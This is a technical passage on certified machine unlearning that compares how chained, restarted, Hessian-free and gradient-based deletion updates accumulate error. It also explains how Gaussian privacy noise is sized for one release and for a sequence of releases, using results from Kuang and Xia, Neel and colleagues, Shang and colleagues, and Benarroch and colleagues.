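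Restarting from ŵ₀ also saves computation, because every derivative in the formula is evaluated at that point. The service can compute each record's gradient and Hessian once and reuse them, subtracting the deleted record's Hessian from a running total at each request. A chained update starts from a new point each time, so the service must recompute the Hessians of all the remaining records. For M single deletions, Kuang and Xia estimate that chaining multiplies this part of the work by a factor of order M. But a service that restarts must keep ŵ₀ as a hidden state, and ŵ₀ still reflects all the deleted records.

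Restarting from ŵ₀ becomes less accurate as more people leave, because the retrained model moves farther from ŵ₀ and a single step has to cover that distance using curvature measured only at ŵ₀. Kuang and Xia bound the resulting error. In their bound, G limits the length of each record's gradient, κ is the smallest curvature of the objective on the remaining data, and K limits how fast that curvature changes as the parameters move.

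The m missing gradients sum to at most mG, so the retrained model lies within mG/κ of ŵ₀. At that distance, the quadratic approximation gets the gradient wrong by at most ½K(mG/κ)². Dividing by κ once more turns this into a limit on the parameter error:

‖w_A − ŵ_A‖ ≤ KG²m²/(2κ³),

where ŵ_A is the retrained model. Both K and κ grow roughly in proportion to n, so the error after m deletions is of order m²/n², up to logarithmic factors.

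The m-th deletion changes this error by a much smaller amount, of order m/n². The errors before and after the deletion share most of their terms, which cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The remainder is similar to m² − (m − 1)² = 2m − 1. Kuang and Xia prove both bounds when the number of parameters is fixed, the losses are smooth and convex, and the number of deletions is small compared with n. With high probability, the bounds hold for every permitted set of deletions at once.

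Ignoring constants and logarithms, these rates allow a parameter error for the message service of about 10⁻¹⁰ after one deletion and 4 × 10⁻⁴ after 2,080. The last deletion alone may change the error by 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is about as much as the linear bound allows chained updates to accumulate over the whole year.

This comparison assumes the worst case, in which every deleted record shifts the parameters in the same direction. The filter with 800 spam and 200 legitimate messages shows how much the error depends on the mix of deleted records. The table gives the parameter error after 100 deletions, calculated for one parameter and no penalty.

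| Messages deleted | Distance retraining moves w | Error with chained updates | Error with restarted updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 legitimate | 0.693 | 0.0023 | 0.138 |
| 100 spam | 0.134 | 0.00005 | 0.0054 |
| 20 legitimate and 80 spam, interleaved | 0 | 0.0002 | 0 |

When only legitimate messages are deleted, restarting each update from the original fit produces about sixty times the error of chaining, where each update starts from the previous one. When the deleted messages match the overall mix, their gradients cancel exactly and the original fit remains correct. Restarting then returns the original fit, while chaining adds a small error because its updates move the model back and forth.

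Kuang and Xia's second bound accounts for such cancellation by replacing mG with the actual length of the sum of the deleted records' gradients. They compared both bounds with observed errors on 100 simulated datasets of 10,000 records each, deleting 32 records at random from each. Both bounds held, and the second was closer to the true error.

### One inverse Hessian for every request

Restarted updates still require a new matrix inversion for each request, because the Hessian changes when a record leaves. Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022), in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, invert the Hessian of the original objective once, store the result and use it for every deletion:

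wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + H₀⁻¹∇ℓⱼ(ŵ₀).

Here H₀ is the Hessian of F₀ at ŵ₀. This update applies the influence function, known in statistics as the infinitesimal jackknife, repeatedly. Each update starts from wₜ₋₁, but the correction does not depend on wₜ₋₁, so the total correction is H₀⁻¹ times the sum of the deleted records' gradients. Removing records one by one therefore gives exactly the same model as removing them in one batch, apart from any noise.

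The stored inverse contains p² numbers, regardless of how many records there are. Each deletion takes about p² operations instead of p³. Suriyakumar and Wilson removed 5,000 digits, about 40% of the training set, from a classifier of 3s and 8s. On average, their method ran 2,611 times faster than retraining and 2,045 times faster than Newton updates that compute a new inverse for each request, and it lost very little test accuracy. They measured speed and accuracy but not the distance from the retrained parameters, so their results reveal little about how much of the deleted data's influence remained.

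The error now has two parts. In the notation used for Kuang and Xia's bound, with B for the most curvature that any one record contributes, Suriyakumar and Wilson prove that it is at most

2BGm²/κ² + KG²m²/κ³.

The first part is new and arises because H₀ still includes the curvature of the deleted records. The second part arises because the curvature changes along the step, as in any Newton update. Both are of order m²/n², so the rate is no worse than for restarted Newton updates, but the method is no longer exact for least squares.

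For example, with the mean of 2, 4 and 9, deleting the 9 and using the old curvature gave 3.67 instead of 3. If the 4 is deleted too, its gradient at the original fit is 1, and the estimate rises to 4, although the correct answer is 2, the only number left. A restarted Newton update would give exactly 2 because it would divide by the remaining curvature of 1. The difference is slight when few records are deleted from a large dataset. But if 40% of the records are deleted and they account for 40% of the curvature, the step is only 60% as long as it should be.

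Suriyakumar and Wilson also identify an error that none of these bounds includes. Developers often choose the penalty's strength by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on held-out records. A record that influenced this choice may later be deleted, but the update does not revisit the choice. In their example, a dataset has n − 1 values of −1/n and one outlier of n. With the outlier, cross-validation selects an infinite penalty, which fixes the estimate at 0. Without it, cross-validation selects no penalty, and retraining gives −1/n. The updated estimate stays at 0, and this gap of 1/n is much larger than the errors of order 1/n² that the noise is meant to hide. A Newton step with a fresh Hessian fails in the same way.

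### One stored correction per record

The methods so far need a Hessian, which is impractical for a model with millions of parameters, and assume that training reached a minimum. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids both requirements by following the training process. It trains the model with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small batch of records and moves the parameters a short distance against the batch's average gradient.

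Imagine a second training run that starts from the same point and uses the same batches, but without record u. Let a be the difference between the second run's parameters and the first's. When a batch of s records includes u, the first run takes a push from u that the second does not, and the difference becomes approximately

a ← (I − ηH)a + (η/s)∇ℓᵤ(w),

where η is the step size and H is the batch's average Hessian at the first run's current parameters w. When the batch does not include u, only the first term applies. At the end of training, a is the correction for deleting u. The service computes one such vector for each record in advance. When someone leaves, it adds that person's vector to the model and erases the vector.

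The calculation needs only the product of H and a vector, which takes about as long to compute as a gradient, and not H itself. The corrections for several records add up, so the order of requests does not matter. In one test on a small neural network with 21,840 parameters, Qiao and colleagues deleted 20% of the training records one at a time, which took 0.03 seconds in total. The vectors took up 0.08 gigabytes, compared with 1.78 gigabytes for a method that stores a Hessian.

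The vectors contain np numbers in total, so they take less space than a p × p matrix only when the model has more parameters than there are records. For the message service, with 100,000 users and 50 parameters, they would take up five million numbers instead of 2,500. Computing them takes on the order of n²p operations. The vectors are also derived from personal data, and Qiao and colleagues suggest that users could keep their own vectors and submit them with a deletion request.

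The error arises because each vector is computed from a run that included everyone else's records. Ben's vector does not change when Ana's record is deleted, although retraining without her record would have followed a different path. The curvature in the recursion is also out of date, because it comes from the original run and includes the deleted records. In the example with 2, 4 and 9, if training uses all the records in every batch, keeps a constant step size and runs until it converges, the vectors give 3.67 after the first deletion and 4 after the second, the same values as the stored inverse.

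Qiao and colleagues prove a better bound for step sizes that shrink by a constant factor at each step. The bound grows only in proportion to m and, for strongly convex objectives, shrinks exponentially as n increases. The advantage they measured was much smaller. After they deleted 30% of the records from a logistic regression, their method's distance to the retrained model was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for both the Newton step and the stored inverse.

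The bound does not formally require convexity, but Qiao and colleagues know of no popular non-convex problem that meets all its conditions. They also find that large step sizes sharply increase the error. The guarantee for their neural network was very weak (ε = 100, δ = 0.1). The network's accuracy was 2.25 percentage points below retraining, while the two Hessian-based methods lost more than ten points.

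They acknowledge that errors accumulate as the service adds more vectors, and that accuracy can fall after many deletions. As a preliminary remedy, they train the model a little further on the remaining data and update the stored vectors of everyone who is left. They propose this for uses that don't need a certified guarantee, such as removing bias.

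## How updates that also correct earlier error keep it bounded

Chained updates let error build up because each step cancels only the deleted record's gradient and leaves the old residual where it was. A service can avoid this by computing the gradient of the whole objective on the remaining data and stepping against that. At wₜ₋₁ this full gradient is rₜ₋₁ − gⱼ, the inherited residual minus the deleted record's gradient. The Newton step becomes

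wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − H⁻¹∇Fₜ(wₜ₋₁) = wₜ₋₁ + H⁻¹(gⱼ − rₜ₋₁),

and it leaves the residual

rₜ = (H̄ − H)H⁻¹(gⱼ − rₜ₋₁).

Now rₜ₋₁ appears only inside the product, where the small change in curvature along the step scales it down. For least squares, H̄ equals H, so the old residual disappears.

In the ten-message filter, the chained update for the second deletion moved w from 1.942 to 1.799, although retraining gives 1.946. At w = 1.942, subtracting the deleted message's gradient of −0.125 from the inherited residual of −0.129 leaves a full gradient of about −0.004. A full Newton step therefore moves w by only 0.004, to within 0.00001 of the retrained value.

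This correction adds little computation, because the full gradient takes on the order of np operations, compared with np² for the Hessian that a chained update computes anyway. With the message service's 50 parameters, it adds roughly 2%.

An accurate gradient also compensates for an inaccurate Hessian. In the earlier example of the mean of 2, 4 and 9, suppose the service always divides by the original curvature of 3. If each update corrects only for the deleted record, deleting the 9 and then the 4 gives 3.67 and then 3.56, although the correct mean is then 2. With the full gradient, the first deletion still gives 3.67. At the second, the gradient is 3.67 − 2 = 1.67, and subtracting a third of it gives 3.11. Each further step on the same data would remove a third of the remaining error.

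### A fixed number of gradient steps

The same idea works without any Hessian. After each deletion, the service takes K ordinary gradient steps on the remaining data, each of the form w ← w − η∇Fₜ(w). Suppose the curvature of the objective lies between κ and L in every direction, and let η = 1/L. One step then multiplies the vector from the minimum to w by I − H̄/L, where H̄ is the average Hessian between the two points. The eigenvalues of that matrix lie between 0 and

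c = 1 − κ/L,

so each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most c, and K steps multiply it by at most cᴷ.

The minimum itself moves at each deletion. At the old minimum ŵₜ₋₁, the gradient of the new objective is −gⱼ. Strong convexity then puts the new minimum within s = M/κ of the old one, where M limits the length of any record's gradient. Let eₜ be the parameter error after request t. The update for that request starts at most eₜ₋₁ + s from its target, so

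eₜ ≤ cᴷ(eₜ₋₁ + s).

Starting from a perfectly trained model and applying this repeatedly gives

eₜ ≤ s(cᴷ + c²ᴷ + … + cᵗᴷ) ≤ cᴷs/(1 − cᴷ).

Each deletion adds the same amount of error, s, but every later update shrinks what is left of it, so the total levels off. With c = 0.98, the ceiling is about 9.4s for K = 5 steps per request and 0.57s for K = 50. If the service never updated its model, the bound after 2,080 deletions would be 2,080s. At K = 5, the error left from any one deletion halves about every seven requests.

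The ceiling is a worst case, which the error approaches only if the minimum keeps moving in the same direction. To lower the ceiling to 0.01s, the service needs 229 steps per request, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 114 more.

Retraining from scratch could use the same steps but would start farther from the minimum. If it starts 1,000 × s away, it needs about 342 steps to come within s. The update saves only those steps, so its relative advantage shrinks as the required accuracy increases.

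### One Newton step per deletion

Newton's method reduces small errors much faster. Let D be the distance from wₜ₋₁ to the retrained model ŵₜ, and let ρ limit how fast the Hessian changes as the parameters move. A full Newton step leaves the error

wₜ − ŵₜ = H⁻¹(H − H̄)(wₜ₋₁ − ŵₜ),

where H̄ is the average Hessian between the two points. The difference H − H̄ has size at most ρD/2, and H⁻¹ has size at most 1/κ. The new error is therefore at most aD², with a = ρ/(2κ). Since D is at most eₜ₋₁ + s,

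eₜ ≤ a(eₜ₋₁ + s)².

A ceiling E has to satisfy E = a(E + s)². This quadratic equation has a real solution only if 4as ≤ 1, and its smaller solution is

E = (1 − 2as − √(1 − 4as))/(2a).

If the error starts at zero, it never exceeds E, because an error of at most E before a request leads to an error of at most a(E + s)² = E after it.

With a = 10 and s = 0.01, the bound is 0.001 after one deletion, 0.00121 after two and 0.00126 after three, and it levels off at about 0.0013. If each deletion instead added 0.001, the bound would reach 0.1 after 100 deletions. The bound also returns to about 0.0013 after a larger disturbance, as long as the inherited error is below the recursion's other fixed point, about 0.079.

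If s is 0.03 instead, 4as is 1.2 and the bound grows without limit, passing 0.1 at the tenth deletion and 2 at the thirteenth. The true error may still be small, but the recursion no longer guarantees it. With these values, taking a second Newton step at each request changes the bound to a³(eₜ₋₁ + s)⁴, which levels off at about 0.0009.

With the constants used earlier for the message service, a = 12.5 and s = 0.002, so 4as is 0.1 and the ceiling is about 0.00005. With the same constants, the bound for chained updates reached 0.2 by the end of the year, about four thousand times this ceiling. Gradient steps could also achieve a ceiling of 0.00005, but they would need about 94 passes over the data per request, roughly twice the work of forming one Hessian with 50 parameters.

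### Feeding release noise back into the next update

In Descent-to-Delete, Neel and colleagues build a certified unlearning method on the gradient recursion. They call a method "strong" if its accuracy does not depend on the number of requests and request t takes at most about log t times as much computation as the first. A "weak" method needs computation that grows as a power of t to maintain its accuracy. They also classify the chained Newton update of Guo and colleagues as weak, because its error grows in proportion to the number of updates.

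Descent-to-Delete is a strong unlearning algorithm when it keeps a hidden state. This follows from the induction above, which shows that a fixed number of steps per request keeps the error below a fixed bound. The same noise level, proportional to that bound, is therefore enough for every release.

Without a hidden state, the next update starts from the noisy release, and the noise becomes part of the inherited error. A simplified version of the recursion shows how much this matters. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of p parameters has a typical length of σ√p. To keep the release at level μ on the scale introduced earlier, the service needs σ = E/μ, where E is the ceiling on the error before noise. The ceiling must then satisfy

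E = cᴷ(E + E√p/μ + s),

which has a positive solution only if cᴷ(1 + √p/μ) is below 1. With 50 parameters, μ = 0.3 and c = 0.98, that takes at least 159 steps. With fewer, each release needs more noise than the last, and the next update cannot remove it.

This calculation uses the typical length of the noise, but a proof must also cover unusually large draws, and the chance of at least one grows with the number of releases. Neel and colleagues allow for them with a factor of log(4pt/δ). Each step multiplies the error by a constant below 1, so the number of extra steps needed to remove this factor is proportional to its logarithm and grows only as log log t. Their summary table gives a looser figure, with the number of steps growing as log t, and the method counts as strong either way.

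*Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* applies this formula to a classifier with 1,280 parameters. The first request takes 339 steps, 261 of which are fixed by the number of parameters and the privacy level. By the same formula, the 2,080th request would need 347 steps.

### Why the number of Newton steps ranges from one to three

Shang and colleagues need one to three Newton steps per deletion, even when the service deletes a fixed share of the dataset one record at a time. In their setting, with about as many parameters as records, one deletion can move the minimum by a distance that does not shrink as the dataset grows, so the simple recursion may not bound the error.

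Their proof uses the fact that this movement spreads thinly over all the parameters and over the predictions for all the remaining records. A record's curvature depends on the model's prediction for that record, so the Hessian changes much less than the length of the movement suggests. If e is the inherited error, one Newton step leaves at most about

n^(−1/2) + n^(−1/2)e + e²,

ignoring constants and logarithms. An inherited error of n^(−1/2) adds only about 1/n to the next one, so the error stays near n^(−1/2) throughout. A second step at the same request squares it, to about 1/n.

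The number of steps then depends on how much noise the guarantee requires and whether that noise carries over to the next request. The table gives orders of magnitude, again omitting logarithmic factors, when the number of deletions is proportional to n.

| Hidden state | Guarantee | Target error before noise | Noise per parameter | Length of noise fed back | Newton steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
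| Allowed | Pointwise | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | none | 1 |
| Allowed | Pathwise | 1/n | n^(−1/2) | none | 2 |
| Forbidden | Pointwise | 1/n | 1/n | n^(−1/2) | 2 |
| Forbidden | Pathwise | 1/n | n^(−1/2) | constant | 3 |

A pathwise guarantee multiplies the noise by about √T. With a target of n^(−1/2), the noise in each parameter would no longer shrink as n grows, and predictions would be less accurate. The service therefore takes a second step to reach a lower target.

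If a hidden state is forbidden, the noise added in one update is fed back into the next. Noise of n^(−1/2) in each of about n parameters has a total length that does not shrink with n, so the e² term in the bound stays large. For a pointwise guarantee, the solution is to aim for 1/n, which permits less noise. The noise fed back then has a length of about n^(−1/2), and two steps reach the target.

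The strictest combination requires the larger noise. Because random noise also spreads evenly over the parameters, the first step still reduces the error to about n^(−1/2), and the second reduces it to about 1/n. But constant and logarithmic factors can leave the error slightly above the target of exactly 1/n, so a third step may be needed.

Shang and colleagues prove that these numbers cannot be lower in general by constructing examples in which fewer steps are not enough. In the example for the strictest setting, every label is zero, so the retrained model is exactly zero whichever records the service deletes. The update only has to remove the noise that the service added at the previous release. The penalty's curvature differs on the two sides of zero, which makes Newton's method slightly inexact. With high probability, two steps leave an error above 1/n at the second request. If the service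 always stopped after two steps, the sequence of releases would fail the pathwise guarantee.

Least squares with an ordinary quadratic penalty needs only one exact Newton step in any setting, because that step reaches the minimum from any starting point.

Shang and colleagues also tracked the error in simulations of logistic regression with 1,200 records and 300 parameters. They deleted 300 records one at a time, without a hidden state, on each of 20 datasets. The target error was 1/1,200. With the pathwise noise level, the model entering the last update was on average 3,347 times the target away from the retrained model. Most of this distance was fed-back noise, which is typically about 3,150 times the target in length. One Newton step reduced the distance to 139 times the target, and the final distance was 0.028 times the target. With the smaller pointwise noise, the final distance was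 0.022 times the target.

Error did not visibly accumulate over three hundred deletions, but the algorithm partly guarantees this by taking steps until it finds that the gradient is small enough. The experiment is better evidence of how quickly Newton steps remove noise than of what would happen with a fixed number of steps and no check.

Their implementation finds each step by the conjugate gradient method, which solves Hd = ∇F approximately using only products of the Hessian H with vectors, so it never forms H itself. The approximation adds a small error, but the next full gradient reflects that error too, so it doesn't accumulate. On data whose largest and smallest curvatures differed widely, ordinary gradient descent needed 125 to 132 times as much computation to meet the same pathwise standard, because c is very close to 1 on such data and each gradient step removes little of the error.

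### Bounded noise and a plateau in CoSU

After each request, CoSU takes K gradient steps on the remaining data and adds Gaussian noise at every step. K can be as low as five, even though CoSU keeps no hidden state. So few steps are enough because its guarantee uses the counterfactual reference, a run of the same procedure in which only the current group was never in the data. That run carries the same kind of noise from earlier requests, so the old noise does not count as a difference between the two runs and helps to hide the difference that remains.

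By the time a group of g records is deleted, it has shifted the model by at most s = gM/κ from the counterfactual run. The K steps shrink this gap to at most cᴷs. The bound on the distance to a fully retrained model is larger than cᴷs by a factor of 1/(1 − cᴷ), because it includes what remains of the gaps from all earlier deletions. Benarroch and colleagues prove that the noise CoSU needs is bounded in terms of the current request's size and privacy level, however many requests came before. If training used no noise and all requests are alike, the first request needs the most noise, because there is no earlier noise to contribute.

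They also prove that the loss in accuracy reaches a plateau. Consider the average amount by which the training loss after request t exceeds its minimum, and let h = g/μ, where μ is the certified level. If every request has size g and level μ, this excess is at most

cᴷᵗA₀ + [Bc²ᴷ/(1 − cᴷ)] · [g²/(1 − cᴷ) + ph²], with B = LM²/(2κ²).

The first term is what remains of the initial training error A₀, and it shrinks with each request. The rest does not depend on t. Inside the last bracket, g²/(1 − cᴷ) comes from the movement of the minimum and ph² from the noise. With the main experiment's 1,280 parameters and μ of 0.133, and five steps per request, the noise term is several thousand times as large as the movement term. The bound therefore suggests that noise causes most of the loss in accuracy and unfinished optimisation very little.

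In that experiment, Benarroch and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 279,306 images by 2,480 writers. They then deleted the data of 100 writers, one writer at a time, each with ε = 0.5. Accuracy was 88.4% before the first deletion.

| Gradient steps per deletion | Share of the steps in retraining | Mean accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 81.0% | 77.4% |
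| 15 | 7.5% | 83.6% | 80.3% |
| 31 | 15.5% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| 51 | 25.5% | 87.4% | 86.6% |

Exact retraining scored 88.3% after the last deletion. With 51 steps, CoSU scored about one point lower and used a quarter of the computation. With five steps, it scored more than seven points lower than retraining, only slightly better than the 79.6% reached by a model trained with differential privacy and never updated.

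In another test, each request deleted the data of up to three writers. The excess loss rose after the largest requests and returned to its usual level within the next few, as the theorem predicts. The bound was about 80 times the measured excess loss.

### Step counts with different reference models

Benarroch and colleagues separately compared CoSU, on 50 deletions of one record each, with two older methods: Descent-to-Delete without a hidden state, and Langevin Unlearning. Langevin Unlearning, which Chien and colleagues introduced in 2024, also takes noisy gradient steps on the remaining data. All three methods kept about 88.5% accuracy. In this comparison, one full retraining took 610 steps.

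| Method | Steps at first request | Steps at fiftieth request | Total, in full retrainings | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSU | 5 | 5 | 0.4 | Same procedure without the current record |
| Descent-to-Delete | 339 | 344 | 28.1 | Retrained without any deleted record |
| Langevin Unlearning | 1 | 24,681 | 1,053 | Retrained without any deleted record |

Because CoSU's reference model differs from the other two, the table does not show that it does the same job for less.

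Langevin Unlearning needed one step for each of the first two requests. From the third, it needed more steps than a full retraining, and the number rose by about 474 with each request. This growth comes from the way the proof combines requests. It does not mean that the model drifts further from the retrained one, because Langevin Unlearning's gradient steps shrink errors in the same way as CoSU's. The proof measures the difference between two distributions by a Rényi divergence of adjustable order α. For each new request, the proof uses the previous request's bound at order 2α, the one before that at 4α, and so on. Each gradient step reduces the bound less at higher orders. Adding more noise delayed the rise but did not slow it.

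Practical certification therefore requires both a bounded parameter error and a proof that carries this bound from one request to the next without losing much. Descent-to-Delete does this by comparing every released model directly with the model retrained on the current data.

In a test that deleted 12 whole writers instead of single records, Descent-to-Delete kept its 88.5% accuracy with 339 to 349 steps per request. CoSU reached 87.2% with 51 steps and 80.3% with five. Descent-to-Delete, the older method, was more accurate and had the stricter reference, but each of its deletions took more than half as long as retraining. Langevin Unlearning would have needed the equivalent of more than 20 retrainings for the first writer alone.

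### What fails without strong convexity

Both recursions depend on κ, the smallest curvature. As κ approaches zero, c approaches 1 and gradient steps stop shrinking the error in flat directions. The bounds on s and a grow without limit because they have κ in the denominator.

This can happen in an ordinary model. Suppose a spam filter has one parameter, w, and no penalty, and its training data holds eight spam messages and one legitimate one. Retraining gives w = 2.079. If the sender of the legitimate message asks for deletion, all the remaining messages are spam, and the loss keeps falling as w grows. No finite w minimizes the loss, so no number of steps can bring the filter close to a retrained model.

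Neel and colleagues handle convex objectives with flat directions by adding a penalty that makes them strongly convex. The update then tracks the minimum of the penalised objective, which differs from that of the original objective. A stronger penalty reduces the noise but increases this difference. With the best compromise they found for a fixed number of steps, ten times as much data reduces the bound on the excess loss by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 100 for an objective that is strongly convex without the penalty.

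A weak method can improve the 2.5 to about 3.2, but its number of steps grows with the square of the request number t, so the hundredth request takes 10,000 times as many steps as the first. Both versions require a hidden state.

When the objective is not even convex, a small gradient no longer shows that the model is close to the retrained one. Take the objective (w² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1. An updated model at −1 has a gradient residual of zero, but if retraining ends at 1, the parameter error is 2. Newton steps can also move toward a maximum. At w = 0.3, the curvature is negative, and the step leads to about −0.07, close to the local maximum at 0.

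Shang et al. and Benarroch et al. both leave such models to future work. Their reasoning can still apply within a region around one minimum if the curvature stays positive there and the updates never leave it. The error relative to that minimum then stays bounded, but retraining may end at a different minimum.

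## Noise added to each release and the guarantee for the whole sequence

The amount of noise a service needs to add to each release depends on its bound on the parameter error, how many models it releases, and whether the noise in one release is related to the noise in the next.

### Sizing the noise to the error bound

Suppose an observer receives one number and knows that it comes from one of two bell curves. Both have a standard deviation of 1, but one is centred at 0 and the other at μ. The observer has to say which. If the observer accepts a false alarm rate of α, the lowest possible rate of missed detections is

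Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

Suppose an observer sees one draw from one of two normal curves, each with variance 1 and with means μ apart, and must decide which curve it came from. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the observer detects the second curve 9% of the time when μ = 0.3 and 91% of the time when μ = 3. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) uses this test to define levels of privacy. Two random outputs are at level μ if telling them apart is at least as hard as telling the two curves apart.

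For a release with Gaussian noise, as before, μ is the parameter error divided by σ. If the error is at most r, the service therefore reaches level μ by setting

σ = r/μ.

Doubling the bound therefore doubles the noise. For the message service, the bounds derived earlier for the end of the year were 0.2 for chained updates and 0.00005 for updates that use the full gradient. At μ = 0.3, chained updates require noise of about 0.7 in every parameter, and full-gradient updates require about 0.00017.

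If the bound is a hundred times too large, so is the noise. The noise must also be equally strong in all directions, because the bound limits the error's length but not its direction.

For an (ε, δ) guarantee, the noise is again proportional to the bound. Shang and colleagues set σ to 2τ√(2 log(1/δ))/ε for a single release, where τ is the largest error they allow. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, σ is 10.5 times τ.

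### Why separate guarantees weaken together

Now suppose the service releases T models, each at level μ and each with fresh noise. The observer has T numbers instead of one, all from curves centred at 0 or all from curves centred at μ. Averaging them leaves the gap between the centres at μ but shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√T. The sequence as a whole is therefore at level

√T · μ.

If the levels differ, their squares add. *Identification, Amplification and Measurement* (2022) gives the combined level for two releases as √(μ₁² + μ₂²). This holds even when the errors point in different directions, because the guarantee allows for an observer who knows the direction of each one.

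| Releases, each at μ = 0.3 | Level of the sequence | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 68% |
| 100 | 3 | 93% |
| 2,080 | 13.7 | over 99.99% |

To keep the whole year's sequence at a level of 0.3, the service could set the level for each release to 0.3/√2,080. Compared with using 0.3 for each release, this makes the standard deviation of the noise about 46 times as large and its variance 2,080 times as large.

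Shang and colleagues use this √T factor for their pathwise guarantee and measured its effect on accuracy in simulations with 600 to 4,800 records. In each run, they deleted a quarter of the records one at a time and recorded the largest loss in accuracy relative to retraining without noise. Each doubling of the dataset divided the average of these losses by about 2.7 with pointwise noise and by about 1.9 with pathwise noise. Retrained models with the same noise lost nearly as much accuracy, so most of the loss seems to come from the noise rather than the updates.

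### Fresh noise or a random walk

The √T rule assumes that each release has independent noise, which an observer can average away. Kuang and Xia compare that design with one in which the releases share most of their noise. Both designs use Kuang and Xia's restarted update, which takes a single Newton step from the original fit. Its error after m deletions is at most about Cm², where C shrinks roughly as 1/n². They fix the maximum number of deletions, M, in advance. The hardest case is M releases, one after each deletion.

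For comparison, suppose the service deletes all M records and releases only the final model. The error is then at most CM², so the noise needs a variance of C²M⁴/μ².

With fresh noise, the error bound at release t is Ct². If every release has noise of variance v, the squared levels add up to

C²(1⁴ + 2⁴ + … + M⁴)/v.

For the sequence to be at level μ, this total must equal μ². The sum of fourth powers is roughly M⁵/5, so v is about C²M⁵/(5μ²), which is M/5 times the benchmark. For M = 100, the exact sum is 2,050,333,330, compared with 100⁴ = 100,000,000 for the single release. The variance is therefore 20.5 times the benchmark, and the standard deviation is 4.5 times that of the single release.

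With fresh noise, this choice already keeps the largest variance as low as possible. Giving every release the same level, μ/10, would require 100 times the benchmark variance at the last release. Equal levels waste protection on the early releases, whose errors are small.

In the random walk, the service keeps the noise from the previous release and adds a new increment:

Zₜ = Zₜ₋₁ + ξₜ, Rₜ = wₜ + Zₜ.

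An observer who already has Rₜ₋₁ learns something new only from the change between Rₜ₋₁ and Rₜ. The old noise and most of the old error cancel in that change. The increment ξₜ therefore has to hide the change in the error, which is at most about C(2t − 1), as shown earlier.

Let dₜ be the bound on that change and S the sum of all M bounds. Kuang and Xia give the increment a variance of dₜS/μ². Its squared level is then dₜ²/(dₜS/μ²) = μ²dₜ/S, and these add up to μ² over the sequence, as required. The variances of the increments add up to S²/μ². Since 1 + 3 + … + (2M − 1) = M², S is CM² and the final variance is

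C²M⁴/μ²,

the same as for the single release. For M = 100, the odd numbers from 1 to 199 add up to 10,000, and the ninety-nine intermediate releases cost almost nothing extra. The earlier releases are also less noisy than the last one. After 50 deletions, the random walk has only a quarter of its final variance, whereas the fresh-noise design uses its full variance from the start.

Kuang and Xia prove that no other Gaussian noise pattern fixed in advance can do appreciably better with these error bounds when M is small relative to n. They also give a version that uses their tighter bound, which is based on the gradients of the records actually deleted. This version can need less noise.

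The random walk's advantage depends on the error changing slowly. Updates that correct earlier error keep it below a ceiling E, but the error can still swing from E in one direction to E in the other, a change of 2E, at each request. Over 100 releases, a random walk sized to such changes would need about 400 times the variance of fresh noise. For a service that uses these updates, the random walk is worth considering only with a separate bound on how much the error changes at each request.

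### Simulations and credit data

In their simulations, Kuang and Xia fitted logistic regressions with four parameters and set μ = 1 for the whole sequence. In one experiment, they increased the number of deletions almost as fast as the size of the dataset, from 46 out of 2,000 records to 1,974 out of 128,000. The table gives the largest noise variance in a sequence, averaged over 100 simulated datasets.

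| Records | Deletions | Fresh noise | Random walk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 46 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 8.2 |
| 128,000 | 1,974 | 0.198 | 0.00056 | 355 |

The sums above predict ratios of 9.7 and 395. The measured ratios are 10% to 15% lower because the full bound on the change in error has small extra terms, which slightly increase the random walk's noise.

With fresh noise, the releases became less accurate overall as the dataset grew. At 128,000 records, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.44 in each parameter and a typical length of almost 0.9, compared with 1 for the true parameter vector. With the random walk, the standard deviation was 0.024 and accuracy improved.

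The theory explains this difference. The standard deviation of fresh noise scales as M^(5/2)/n², so it vanishes in large datasets if M grows more slowly than n^(4/5). The standard deviation of the random walk scales as M²/n², which vanishes if M grows more slowly than n. This experiment let M grow as n^(9/10), between the two limits. In another experiment, M grew as √n and both designs became more accurate, although the random walk was still the more accurate of the two.

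Kuang and Xia also used records of 30,000 credit card clients to predict who would default. They trained a model with six parameters on 24,000 of the records and deleted 16 in random order, repeating this 100 times. Both versions of the random walk stayed closer to the retrained model than fresh noise did, in parameters and in predictions, and the version that used the deleted records' gradients was closest. The designs cannot differ much after only 16 deletions. The calculated variance for fresh noise is 3.7 times that for the random walk, so the standard deviation is less than twice as large.

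All 16 updates took about 5 milliseconds in total, or 6 for the version that used the gradients, compared with 22 for retraining. Saving 17 milliseconds has little practical value, so this test is more informative about noise than about speed. The saving was larger in the biggest simulation, where 1,974 updates took 0.05 seconds and retraining took 17 seconds.

These results require the same conditions as the error bounds: smooth convex losses, a fixed number of parameters and few deletions relative to n. The factor of M/5 and the match with a single release are limits as the dataset grows, although the simulations came close to both. Kuang and Xia leave models with many parameters to future work, and their results do not cover neural networks.

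### Comparing the models before and after a deletion

Even exact retraining can reveal whose record was deleted, as the sums published before and after Alice's deletion showed, and noise scaled to the parameter error is not designed to prevent this. With the constants used earlier for the message service, one deletion can move the minimum by 0.002, while a single one-step update has an error of at most 0.0001. Noise that hides this error at μ = 0.3 has a standard deviation of 0.00033. If the service adds this noise to the models before and after Ana's deletion, and her record moves the minimum by the full 0.002, the two models differ by more than four standard deviations of their combined noise. An observer who knows which way her record would move the model can tell whether she was deleted about 98% of the time.

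More data makes the mismatch worse, because the movement shrinks as 1/n and the error as 1/n². The random walk uses less noise than adding fresh noise to each release, but it reveals each deletion much more clearly, even though both sequences are equally hard to distinguish from retraining. With 100,000 records, 100 deletions, μ = 1 and all other constants set to 1, the last deletion moves the model by about 70 times the standard deviation of the random walk's final increment. With fresh noise, it moves the model by only 1.6 times the standard deviation of the difference between the last two releases.

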